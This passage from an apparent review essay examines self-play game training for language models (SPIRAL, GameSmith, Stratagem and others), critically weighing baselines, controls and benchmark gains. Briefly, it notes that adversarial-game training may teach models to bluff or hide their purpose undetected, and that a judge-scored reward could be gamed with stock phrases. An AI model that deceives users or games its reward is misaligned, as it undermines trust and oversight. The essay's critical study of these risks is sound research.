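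Competition may explain the difference, but so may the number of games and their range of topics. These models played 10,000 self-play games, compared with roughly 50,000 for SPAG, and their games covered objects or cities instead of a large part of the English vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues suspect the narrow range of topics in the case of Guess My City. The comparison shows that Adversarial Taboo was the better training game here, but it doesn't isolate the part of the game that helped.

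Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not adequately study possible harms. They do not establish whether the models learned to cheat, bluff or use other tricks to win. This is a concern because a good attacker in this game has to hide its purpose from the defender, and the benchmarks would not detect whether the models had begun to do the same in other conversations.

### Three games and one shared model

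In SPIRAL's main runs, Liu and colleagues trained the model only on games, with no imitation stage, instruction data or penalty for drift. Training is online, so the model plays a batch of games, updates all its parameters and then plays both sides of the next batch with the new version. A run on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, lasted 400 updates and took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors.

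The games come from *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source collection of competitive text games. In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board and benefit from looking ahead. Kuhn poker is a simplified poker game played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. A player can then check, bet one more chip, call a bet or fold.

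Playing even this small game well requires some probability. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet cannot win, so folding, which loses one chip, is better than calling, which loses two. With the queen, calling wins two chips if the opponent is bluffing with the jack and loses two if the opponent holds the king. If the probability of a bluff is $q$, calling is worth $2q-2(1-q)=4q-2$ on average. Folding is worth −1, so calling is better when $q$ is greater than one quarter.

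In the third game, Simple Negotiation, the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. Each resource has a different value to each player, so a trade can increase the value of both players' holdings. Their final rewards are still opposite, and at most one player wins.

One policy plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which side it is playing. The reward depends only on the result, with no extra weight for quick wins.

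### A baseline for each game and role

Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each role in each game, six in total, and call this role-conditioned advantage estimation. If the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 70 per cent of games and loses 30 per cent, its baseline should be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. A single baseline for both roles would settle at 0, because the two players' rewards always sum to 0. On average, training would then reinforce whatever the first player wrote, just because it moved first.

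Nobody knows the expected rewards in advance, and they change as the model learns. The program therefore tracks each one with a moving average:

$$b\leftarrow 0.95\,b+0.05\,R$$

If the baseline is 0.4, a win raises it to 0.43 and a loss lowers it to 0.33. The program updates the baseline before subtracting it, so a win counts as 0.57 and a loss as −1.33. Both training signals are exactly 5 per cent smaller in magnitude than the values above, so the ratio between them is unchanged.

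### When the reasoning text disappears

In an ablation, Liu and colleagues removed only the baselines. Within about 100 updates, the model's written reasoning shrank from around 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it began to answer with just a move, such as "bet". Its average on mathematics benchmarks fell from 35 to 12 per cent, and its average on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44 to 40 per cent. With the baselines, the written reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the general reasoning average rose from 40 to 47 per cent.

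The size of the gradients varied erratically and then dropped to nearly zero after 200 updates, which may explain why the model did not recover. A model that is almost certain to write one short reply rarely tries anything else. As the probability of that reply approaches 1, the gradient of its log-probability approaches zero, so wins and losses have almost no effect on the parameters.

The initial cause of the collapse is less clear. Liu and colleagues attribute it to noise that the baselines would have removed, but the amount looks modest. In the 70-to-30 example, subtracting the baseline reduces the average squared reward only from 1 to 0.84. In a SPIRAL run with the baselines in place, the first player won 42.7 per cent of self-play games at the start and 62.4 per cent at the end. By the same calculation, subtracting the baseline would reduce the average squared reward by about 2 per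 cent at the start and 6 per cent at the end. These win rates may be averages over games that are individually more lopsided. The ablation is good evidence that role baselines prevented collapse in this set-up, but weaker evidence that they did so by removing noise.

### SPIRAL's benchmark results

Liu and colleagues used eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The averages were:

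| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.3 | 71.9 | 75.3 |

The first three are base models, which are trained to continue text and have had little or no training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other three had already had instruction or reasoning training and gained 1 to 2. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues report that the average rose from 74.10 to 75.91, but their eight scores average 74.3 before and 75.3 after, and three of the eight fell.

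Imitation is a demanding comparison for self-play because the model learns the same games from a stronger model's examples. Increasing the imitation data from 25,000 to 52,000 games did not help, and Qwen3-4B-Base still averaged 39.7.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a mixture of games works best, but their results only partly support this. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.4 after training on Kuhn poker alone, 41.3 on tic-tac-toe alone and 40.0 on negotiation alone. Training on all three gave 44.5, but training on tic-tac-toe and poker gave 41.3, less than poker alone.

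They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RLVR on about 12,000 mathematics problems. This gave an average of 46.0, only 1.5 points more than training on the games. Self-play followed by RLVR gave 46.5, and the reverse order gave about 48. If the model had learned entirely different things from the games and the mathematics problems, the combined gain should have been far larger. The model could apparently have learned much of what it gained from the games from mathematics problems instead.

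### How poker might help with algebra

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learns habits of reasoning in the games and applies them to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the mathematics attempts. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games and 28 per cent of the attempts, and searches for patterns in 35 and 45 per cent.

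In one game, for instance, the model held the jack and separately worked out the cost of folding and the cost of calling before it folded. In a mathematics problem, it had to find whole numbers that satisfy $m^2+2\cdot 3^n=m(2^{n+1}-1)$. It went through the values of $n$ one at a time and found solutions at $n=3$ and $n=5$.

The resemblance is real, but the percentages do not show that anything transferred from the games to mathematics. Mathematics problems often call for case analysis, so a model that had improved at them for another reason would use it too. In an online summary, Liu and colleagues describe the habits as ones the pretrained model already has, which self-play selects and strengthens. That fits the small gains in models that had already been trained to reason.

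### What a before-and-after test can show

The games contain no mathematics problems, so the model cannot have memorised benchmark answers while it played. Liu and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds and got 44.5 ± 0.5 for self-play and 39.6 ± 0.4 for imitation. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores, but we cannot tell from them what the model learned.

Self-play may have mostly taught the base models to finish a reply in the required form. At the start of training, the average game lasted 1.69 moves, but winning tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many early games probably ended because one player wrote an invalid reply. Over the first 128 updates, the average game lengthened to 7.6 moves, while the reasoning before each move shrank from 4,061 tokens to 1,609.

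Results on unfamiliar games support the same conclusion. In Pig Dice, a game of deciding when to stop rolling a die, the base model won 0.2 per cent of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash. After training on Kuhn poker, it won 98.8 per cent. The gain does not seem to depend on learning about probability from poker, since models trained only on tic-tac-toe or only on negotiation won 97.6 and 98.6 per cent, respectively. An instruction-tuned model with no SPIRAL training also won 97.6 per cent.

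Other evidence suggests that the models learned more than the form of a reply. Self-play scored 4.8 points higher than imitation, which also teaches the form. On three enlarged versions of the training games, including tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board and poker with five cards, models won 36.1 per cent of games after self-play and 18.4 per cent after imitation, compared with 11.0 per cent for the base model.

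On the benchmarks, Liu and colleagues gave the base model worked examples in its prompt, showing the expected form, and gave the trained models none. This makes the comparison harder for SPIRAL, but it also means that the prompt changed along with the model. Such details can affect scores considerably. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scores 65.8 per cent in their online summary and 73.4 in the current paper. The model is the same, so the 7.6-point difference presumably comes from how they ran the test. It is larger than the 4.8-point rise after self-play, from 73.4 to 78.2.

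In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with SPIRAL's official code. It scored 45 per cent on the mathematics benchmark AMC-23, compared with 50 per cent for the untrained model. Li and colleagues compared SPIRAL's three games with other training data of equal size.

### Opponents that do not learn

SPIRAL includes a control in which Qwen3-4B-Base trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent. The model averaged 29.6 on the eight benchmarks after training against Mistral-Small-3 and 33.4 after training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, compared with 34.0 before training and 43.4 after self-play on the same game. These results suggest that exposure to poker and practice with the reply format are not enough to improve benchmark scores.

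Liu and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed opponent encourages a model to exploit that opponent's particular weaknesses, whereas training against a constantly changing copy of itself forces it to reason. Consistent with this, the model's win rate against Gemini rose from zero at update 16 to 37.5 per cent at update 128 and 62.5 per cent at update 384, but its benchmark average ended slightly below where it had started.

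Self-play and training against a fixed opponent also differ in how much a beginner can learn. A player that loses every game learns almost nothing from its results, whereas two equally weak copies of a model still produce winners and losers. Liu and colleagues describe a related problem in which training against an opponent that moves at random collapsed altogether. To earn a reward, the model has to produce valid moves for a whole game. If each reply is valid with probability 0.8, five in a row are valid with probability 0.33, and the probability is lower still in longer games. Part of the advantage of self-play may therefore come from the early updates, before either side has a strategy to exploit.

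### An even win rate

A rising win rate against a fixed opponent shows that a player has improved, at least against that opponent, but a win rate in self-play can't show this because the opponent changes too. Liu and colleagues had the model play the version of itself from 16 updates earlier, and it won 52.3 per cent of the games at update 16, 51.7 per cent at update 128 and 50.9 per cent at update 384. In their online summary, they interpret this balance as confirmation that the opponent evolves with the model and continues to challenge it.

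The numbers do not support that conclusion, because a model that had stopped learning would produce nearly the same ones. Two identical copies that swap seats split their games evenly on average, whatever their skill. A model that is improving slowly but steadily wins slightly more than half its games against a recent copy of itself. Players whose strategies cycle, as in matching pennies, can also stay close to 50 per cent.

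Small departures from a 50 per cent win rate would matter over a whole run. Suppose each version beats the one from 16 updates before in 51.5 per cent of games, so its odds of winning are 51.5 to 48.5, or about 1.062. If such advantages multiply, as chess rating systems assume, then after 384 updates the model's odds of beating the original are $1.062^{24}\approx 4.2$, a win rate of 81 per cent. If the win rate were exactly 50 per cent each time, the model would end up no stronger than it began.

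Telling the two cases apart takes thousands of games. The standard error of a win rate near one half is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ games, so a win rate of 51.5% is two standard errors above one half only after about 4,400 games. Even a reliable lead would not be enough, because the odds no longer multiply across matchups when strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

Win rates against outside opponents are better evidence of improvement. Cheng and colleagues had their models play Taboo against GPT-4, and the win rate rose with every training epoch. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) uses the same kind of test, with four opponents and six games. For SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues report that the average win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 12.5 per cent before training to 51.8 at update 256 and 67.4 at update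 400. The individual figures for poker and negotiation are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very few games per test. In a separate comparison, the trained model's win rate across the three games was 47.1 per cent, compared with 18.2 for the base model. The model did get better at the games, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A win rate against outside opponents still measures only skill at the game, and a model can keep improving at poker after it has stopped improving at mathematics. Liu and colleagues mention that performance gains began to level off after long training. The model's win rate against recent copies of itself would not have shown this, because it would have stayed near half.

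## Control experiments on where the gains come from

A model that trains on games learns to win more often, but it also practises finishing its replies in the required form. In some studies, it first learns to imitate a stronger model. Any of these could raise its benchmark scores. *GameSmith* (Li et al., October 2026) compares several of these explanations on four models and 13 benchmarks.

### Games written inside templates

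GameSmith needed many more games than SPIRAL's three, so Li and colleagues had GPT-5 write them. If a model writes all the code for a game, that code may reward the wrong player. To limit this risk, they put the code that assigns rewards, displays the position and hides private information into three fixed templates, one for each of SPIRAL's games. GPT-5 then wrote the rules in English and programmed only a few short functions, such as one that lists the legal moves or ranks a hand of cards. In one of the resulting betting games, the winning hand is the one with the higher sum of ranks modulo some number. In one of the grid games, both players place the same mark, and whoever completes a line loses.

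A program that runs without errors may still implement the wrong game. Li and colleagues therefore gave the English rules to a model from another family, Qwen3-32B, which wrote its own version without seeing the original program. They played the same moves in both versions from 60 random starting points and rejected the game if any result differed. This check rejected only one game during production. But when Li and colleagues planted 30 faults in SPIRAL's games, it was the only check that caught a win being awarded to the loser. A game with this fault still ends properly and its rewards still sum to zero, so it passes any test that doesn't depend on the game's rules.

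Another fault produced games that stalled when both players were sensible. In one negotiation game, the scoring made every available trade bad for at least one side, so two sensible players never traded and always drew. The first tests missed the problem because they used random players, which did trade. Li and colleagues added a test with players that maximise their own score.

Of the 80 proposed games, 26 were accepted. Together with SPIRAL's three games, they form 29 families, which have 336 variants that differ in rules, board size or wording. Li and colleagues read ten of the accepted games line by line, and eight matched their rules exactly. One of the other two rounded scores to whole numbers, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

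### Imitation alone

Training began with distillation. Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and each smaller model learned to reproduce its reasoning and moves. This stage uses no reward. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave other copies of each model the same amount of text from the same teacher, taken either from SPIRAL's three games or from logic, spatial and mathematics problems. A format-only control kept the prompts and moves from the new games but deleted the reasoning. The average scores on the 13 benchmarks were:

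| Model | Before training | Format only | Non-game reasoning | SPIRAL's games | New games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the new games raised the average by 17.0 points, and the non-game problems raised it by 15.3. Most of the improvement therefore required worked reasoning from a stronger model, but not games.

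The non-game data had the advantage of known answers, which let Li and colleagues discard every wrong solution, and 43 per cent of it was competition mathematics. The games needed no known answers, yet Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.7 on the five mathematics benchmarks after imitating play in the new games and 40.6 after training on the non-game data. Li and colleagues suggest that the new betting and trading games help because players have to do arithmetic to score hands and inventories. This would fit the finding that training on the new games gave scores 6.1 points higher in mathematics, and slightly lower in logic and spatial tasks, than training on SPIRAL's games. They did not test this explanation by removing the arithmetic games.

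Mistral-Nemo-Instruct is the exception. It gained 10.6 points from non-game reasoning and 4.8 from the new games, but lost 0.4 from SPIRAL's games. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, fell from 32.2 to 20.1 after it imitated play in the new games. Game text can evidently be a poor substitute for other reasoning text, depending on the model.

The format-only control taught the models to answer without thinking, so its scores do not show that format is unimportant. Qwen3-4B-Base put its answer in the first 32 characters of 99.9 per cent of its replies, and the three larger models often wrapped their answers in square brackets, as if making a move in a game. All three successful datasets taught the model to reason first and then give a final answer in a box. The experiment shows that removing the reasoning badly hurts performance, but it does not show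 how much of the 15 to 17 points comes from better reasoning and how much from reliably finishing a reply.

### A baseline for hundreds of games

After distillation, the models played against copies of themselves and learned from the results. SPIRAL's running average for each game and seat adapts slowly. If a first player's expected reward is 0.4 and the average starts at 0, the average reaches only about 0.16 after ten matches. That matters little when training uses three different games, but with hundreds of variants, most are played too few times for their averages to adapt.

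Li and colleagues' alternative, CRAB, pools information across games. At each update the model plays every sampled variant five times. The baseline for one of these games combines the average reward $\bar y$ from the other plays of that variant with a prediction $m$:

$$b=\frac{n\,\bar y+\kappa\,m}{n+\kappa}$$

$n$ is the number of other plays, normally 4, and $\kappa$ is also 4, so the two estimates normally get equal weight. The prediction comes from a linear model fitted to all earlier games. It adds up one number for each rule, one for each size setting and one for the seat, so it can predict the expected reward even for a variant the language model has never played. Suppose a player won three of the other four games and lost one, an average of 0.5, and the prediction is 0.1. The baseline is then 0.3, and a win counts as 0.7.

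To check this, Li and colleagues froze a partly trained model and had it play 1,500 games. The baseline's mean squared error was 0.240 with the batch average alone, 0.129 with the prediction alone and 0.096 with both, as in CRAB. Overall noise falls much less, because most of it comes from variation in the results of individual games. Adding that variance of 0.92 to each error gives 1.16 for the batch average and 1.02 for CRAB, a fall of about 12 per cent.

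CRAB also uses a fixed program to make a rough estimate of who is ahead in the current position, and subtracts half of that estimate. A strong move in a lost position can therefore count for more than a routine move in a winning one. Replacing CRAB with SPIRAL's baseline removes both this estimate and the pooling, so the comparison does not show whether the estimate or the pooling helped.

### What self-play adds

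The table gives the 13-benchmark averages on the new games, before and after self-play with each baseline.

| Model | After imitation | Self-play, SPIRAL's baseline | Self-play, CRAB | Gain with CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 | +2.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 | +0.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 | +0.3 |

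Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 19.4 points in total, and self-play contributed about an eighth of that. The gain from self-play also depended on the algorithm. With SPIRAL's baseline, the same model playing the same games gained only 0.2 points, and two of the four models got worse.

The smallest gains are hard to distinguish from noise. When Li and colleagues repeated the evaluation of three versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, the average scores changed by up to 0.4 points, more than GLM's gain. Each self-play score also comes from a single run and a checkpoint selected from several, whereas each imitation score comes from the end of training. Selecting among noisy scores tends to favour the higher ones.

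The evidence for the Qwen gains is stronger. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the model trained with CRAB scored above its starting score at every checkpoint. A second set of runs, which played each sampled variant once instead of five times, produced gains of 2.5, 2.5, 0.7 and 0.2 points on the four models, listed in the table's order.

It is less clear that these gains came from learning to win. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 54 game variants that it had not trained on, against an instruction-tuned model of the same size. Qwen3-4B-Base won 39.7 per cent of best-of-three series after imitation and 42.5 per cent after self-play with CRAB. Each figure is based on 702 series, so the difference is about one standard error. The model trained on SPIRAL's three games improved more at play, from 26.7 to 33.5 per cent, but less on the benchmarks, where its average rose by 1.9 points, compared with 2.4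 points after training on the new games.

### The number of games

To test whether variety matters, Li and colleagues held the amount of imitation data constant and changed the number of game families. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 with 4 families and 63.5 with 23, with the largest gain between 4 and 8. The averages come from three random selections of families, so one lucky selection is unlikely to explain the trend. When they used all 29 families and increased the amount of data instead, the score rose from 57.0 to 62.3 over the first 1,000 or so recorded games and then levelled off.

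Four game families scored 59.1, lower than the 60.6 for SPIRAL's three games in the main comparison, so the new games do not seem to be individually better. Their advantage appears to come from including more kinds of games. But this experiment varied only the games that the model imitated, so it does not show that training the model to win more kinds of games would have the same effect.

Variety seems to keep self-play from stalling in draws. On SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from 7–13 per cent early in training to 25–31 per cent at the end, depending on the model. On the new games with CRAB, the share ended at 5–14 per cent.

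### Does self-play beat imitation?

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 after self-play and 39.7 after imitation, so Liu and colleagues concluded that self-play works better. In GameSmith, imitation produced nearly all of the gain, though the two results conflict less than they appear to.

Both groups used Qwen3-32B as the teacher, so the choice of teacher does not explain the difference. But they prepared the teacher's games differently. Liu and colleagues kept 25,000 winning games, while Li and colleagues used 8,208 recorded games and made eight training passes over them.

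The difference in benchmarks between the two studies matters more. Both used seven of the same or similar benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. Imitating play in SPIRAL's three games raised the average on these seven by 5.7 points in Liu and colleagues' study and by 6.7 in Li and colleagues'. GameSmith's other six benchmarks, which Liu and colleagues did not use, are short puzzles, such as working out the order of several objects from clues or tracking objects as people swap them. The same imitation raised the average on these puzzles by 25 points, which accounts for about three quarters of its total effect across all 13 benchmarks.

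The two groups also measured the untrained model differently. It scored 73.4 on MATH500 in Liu and colleagues' tests but 63.2 in Li and colleagues', where it reached 73.4 only after imitating play in SPIRAL's games. Liu and colleagues' prompt apparently produced some of the gain that Li and colleagues count as coming from imitation, without any training.

The starting point may matter most. Liu and colleagues began self-play with an untrained base model, which still had to learn to reason at length and finish its replies. Li and colleagues began every self-play run with a model that had already learned this from its teacher. Self-play then added 0.3 to 2.8 points, similar to the 1 to 2 points that Liu and colleagues found on models with earlier instruction or reasoning training. Imitation and self-play may therefore teach a base model many of the same things, so whichever comes second adds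 less. Testing this would require running self-play on GameSmith's games from the untrained base model and comparing it with imitation on the same benchmarks.

### Reweighting wins by their reasoning

Feng and colleagues argue in *Stratagem* (April 2026) that the result of a game is too coarse a reward. A player can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the possible cases and calculating the expected value of each move. A win reinforces both habits equally, though only the second would help with a mathematics problem.

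They therefore have GPT-4 read the player's reasoning and give it two scores. The transferability score $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and is high for reasoning that uses general concepts and clear steps. The evolution score $\psi$ runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions. If $A_{\text{game}}$ is the usual reward minus its baseline, training uses

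$$A_{\text{mod}}=A_{\text{game}}\cdot\varphi+0.2\,\psi$$

The first term makes the model learn more from games with abstract reasoning, whether the result rewards or penalises it. In the earlier example, the first player's wins count as 0.6 and losses as −1.4. If $\varphi$ is 0, both become 0 and the model learns nothing from the result. If $\varphi$ is 1, both keep their full size, so the model gets the full penalty when abstract reasoning loses. Over many games, these rewards and penalties average out to zero unless abstract reasoning wins more often than the baseline predicts.

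Only the second term directly rewards a style of reasoning, and it does so whether the player wins or loses. Both players can earn this bonus in the same game, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The bonus is small compared with the reward for winning, but it has the same structure as the format bonus that can make two players prefer stock replies to reasoning.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games with and without this change. They report that with the change, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, and its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the model went from 3 correct answers to 6 on the 2024 exam and from 1 to 4 on the 2025 exam. Their rerun of SPIRAL without the change got 3 and 2 correct answers. A gain of three problems on each exam,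 from one training run, is weak evidence for a doubling. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, averaged their AIME scores over 32 attempts at each problem.

The rerun is informative about SPIRAL too. Its drop from 50 to 45 per cent on AMC-23, where Stratagem scored 60, amounts to just two problems, because these scores fit a set of 40. More telling is the average over the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used:

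| Qwen3-4B-Base | Before training | After SPIRAL | After Stratagem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by Feng and colleagues | 33.1 | 37.5 | 43.3 |
| Tests by Liu and colleagues | 34.0 | 44.5 | – |

SPIRAL gained 4.4 points in the rerun and 10.5 in the original study. Stratagem clearly outscored the rerun but scored below SPIRAL's published result. The two SPIRAL results differ by more than the improvement that Feng and colleagues attribute to their method, so we cannot tell from this comparison which method is better.

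Feng and colleagues also tried five values for the weight on $\psi$ and kept 0.2 because it scored best overall on these same benchmarks. With a weight of 0.3, the AMC-23 score fell to 47.5 per cent, below the untrained model's.

Stratagem also uses GPT-4 as a judge, although the main attraction of self-play with game-outcome rewards was that it needed no judge. GPT-4's instructions list phrases such as "expected value" as signs of high abstraction, so a model could raise its score by learning to use such phrases. During training $\varphi$ rose to between 0.7 and 0.8, which could reflect better reasoning, better-sounding reasoning or both.

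One of Feng and colleagues' examples shows the difference. They present a poker reply as a formal expected-value calculation, but the reply gives the expected loss from folding as 0 chips and the risk of calling as 2. Folding loses the chip the player has already staked, so the figures should be 1 and 2, or 0 and 1 if only new chips count.

To check the judge, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash score about 200 of the same games. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.61 to 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The models recognise much the same features in a text, but their agreement does not show that those features make reasoning transfer. Any mistakes in the instructions the judges share could also affect all of their scores.

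### Other games and other opponents

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, which already had reasoning training, on two competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and one cooperative game, a small version of Hanabi in which both players earn a point for every card they play correctly. They supplemented the game scores with rewards for format and short replies. The model's average on seven benchmarks was 60.7 before training, 61.4 after poker alone, 62.1 after Hanabi alone, 63.5 after tic-tac-toe alone and 62.8 after all three. If the gains depended on winning against an opponent, Hanabi should not have produced a higher average than poker.

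But these differences are small, and the tests may measure more than reasoning. On AQUA, a multiple-choice algebra test, the untrained model scored 39.8 by itself and 80.7 when several copies of it discussed each question. Discussion may have helped, but a jump that large suggests the model alone often failed because of something other than poor reasoning, such as not giving its answer in the expected form. AQUA accounts for more than half of the three-point gain that Yuan and colleagues measured for a SPIRAL model.

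*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* compares training against different opponents. Its training method, SCO-PAL, estimates the value of each move from how often the games containing it ended in a win, then trains the model to prefer the good moves. The opponents ranged from a player that moves at random to a search program that looks ahead by simulating up to 1,000 games. Before training, Qwen2-7B-Instruct won 57 per cent of its games against the random player and 5 per cent against the strongest program. Training on games against itself, an opponent of equal strength, gave the best results.

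One explanation for the gains from self-play is that evenly matched games contain a balanced mixture of good and bad moves. To test this, the study took the games against a weak search program and duplicated moves until the numbers of good and bad moves matched those from self-play. Performance got worse. The copies added no new positions, so this result suggests that balance is not enough and that the variety of positions in self-play also matters.

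Here too, imitation and self-play worked together. The model first copied games between two search programs, and self-play training then raised its win rate against the strongest program by another 2.4 points.

SCO-PAL also raised the average win rate against four opponents from 32 to 50 per cent, but the score on the knowledge test MMLU barely changed, from 70.54 to 70.65. Games may be less likely to improve knowledge than mathematics or logic, but the study includes no benchmark for either of those, where a larger gain might have appeared.

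### Random rewards

The most direct test of whether winning matters would keep the games, the model and the training program the same but choose the rewarded player by coin toss. If benchmark scores rose anyway, winning could not be the cause. Neither GameSmith nor SPIRAL includes this control.

Gains from self-play may not depend on the game outcomes, because random rewards can also improve language models at mathematics. This is surprising, since the policy gradient averages zero when the reward is unrelated to the reply. Individual runs still drift, and researchers disagree about why some drift towards better answers. Some suspect that the models had already seen the test problems. Others point to clipping, a common rule that limits how far one update can change a probability and may favour replies that are already likely. A third explanation is that an accurate model produces few wrong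 answers for a random reward to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released versions from many stages of its training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers could not explain all of the gains. They compared a version from the end of general training on web text with one from shortly afterwards, when training on more selected material had begun. Both were trained on the same replies with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the replies came from the later version, the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 percentage points from a starting score of 2.5 per cent, and the later version gained 13.7 points from a starting score of 13.5 per cent. Since the replies and rewards were identical, the number of wrong answers that happened to be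 rewarded cannot explain the difference.

The prompt mattered as well. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23 per cent. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability that a model already has but does not yet use reliably. Some runs improved far more than others, so a single successful run is weak evidence about the reward.

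SPIRAL's largest gains were on base models, which are the most likely to have unused abilities of this kind. Liu and colleagues address the objection that random rewards might also bring out these abilities. They note that an opponent who moves at random makes the rewards partly random, and that training against one collapsed. But this is a poor test of purely random rewards, because the result still depends on the model's own moves, and an invalid move can still lose the game.

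Other controls suggest that not all reinforcement learning produces these gains. In SPIRAL, training against a fixed opponent improved benchmark scores less than self-play did. In GameSmith, the SPIRAL baseline produced little or no gain on three of four models. In both cases the models received real game results and practised the same kind of reply as in the successful runs, so extra training alone cannot explain those runs' gains. The cause could be the stability of the training as much as the information in the wins.

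*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports the closest experiment to shuffling a game reward. A generator produces programs as training material for a very small model, and is rewarded for programs that match the model's current progress, not for winning. In one ablation, the researchers shuffled these rewards among the programs in a batch, so that the rewards kept their sizes but no longer identified the useful programs. The model's error on ordinary text was 5.34 with the real rewards, 5.96 with shuffled ones and 7.75 without a trained generator. The researchers stress how much shuffling hurt, but about three quarters of the improvement remained.

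The same test would be feasible for games. GameSmith's twelve main self-play runs took about 9,100 GPU-hours, or roughly 760 each. One more run from the same distilled model, with the wins shuffled among the players, would show how much of the 2.4 points depends on who won.

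## Experiments that change how far the players' interests conflict

SPIRAL, SPAG and GameSmith train models on games with a winner and a loser. MARSHAL's result with Hanabi suggests that a cooperative game may work about as well, but Hanabi differs from poker in its rules as well as its payoffs. Liao and colleagues used a single game and changed only how far the players' interests conflict.

### One bargaining game, three objectives

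In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. An item may be worth different amounts to the two players, and neither sees the other's values. After exchanging messages, each player submits a private list of the items it wants. If the two lists add up to the whole collection, each player scores the value of the items it listed. Otherwise, both score zero.

Suppose there are one book, two hats and three balls. Anna values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing. Ben values the book at 1, each ball at 3 and the hats at nothing. The whole collection is worth 10 to each of them, but both want the book, so they cannot both score 10. With Liao and colleagues' reward of $X+\lambda Y$, where $X$ is a player's own score and $Y$ the other's, Anna and Ben receive:

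| Outcome | Cooperative ($\lambda=1$) | Mixed ($\lambda=0$) | Strictly competitive ($\lambda=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna takes the book and hats, Ben the balls | 19 and 19 | 10 and 9 | 1 and −1 |
| Anna takes the hats, Ben the book and balls | 16 and 16 | 6 and 10 | −4 and 4 |
| No agreement | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the strictly competitive version, a player who comes out behind in a deal would have done better without one, and can always prevent it by submitting a list that doesn't fit. Two players who knew each other's values would have no reason to accept anything except an exact tie, so even perfect players may often fail to agree.

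Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 by filtered imitation. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, which gave 1,000 records, one for each player in each game. They then trained the model to reproduce the records with above-average scores. Before training, the model averaged 0.4 points in the mixed version and 0.7 in the cooperative one. Because scores are whole numbers, the first filter kept every record with a positive score, so the first round taught the model to reach a deal, even a poor one.

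| Objective and partner | Score before | Score after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, own copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative, people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| Mixed, own copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Mixed, people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |

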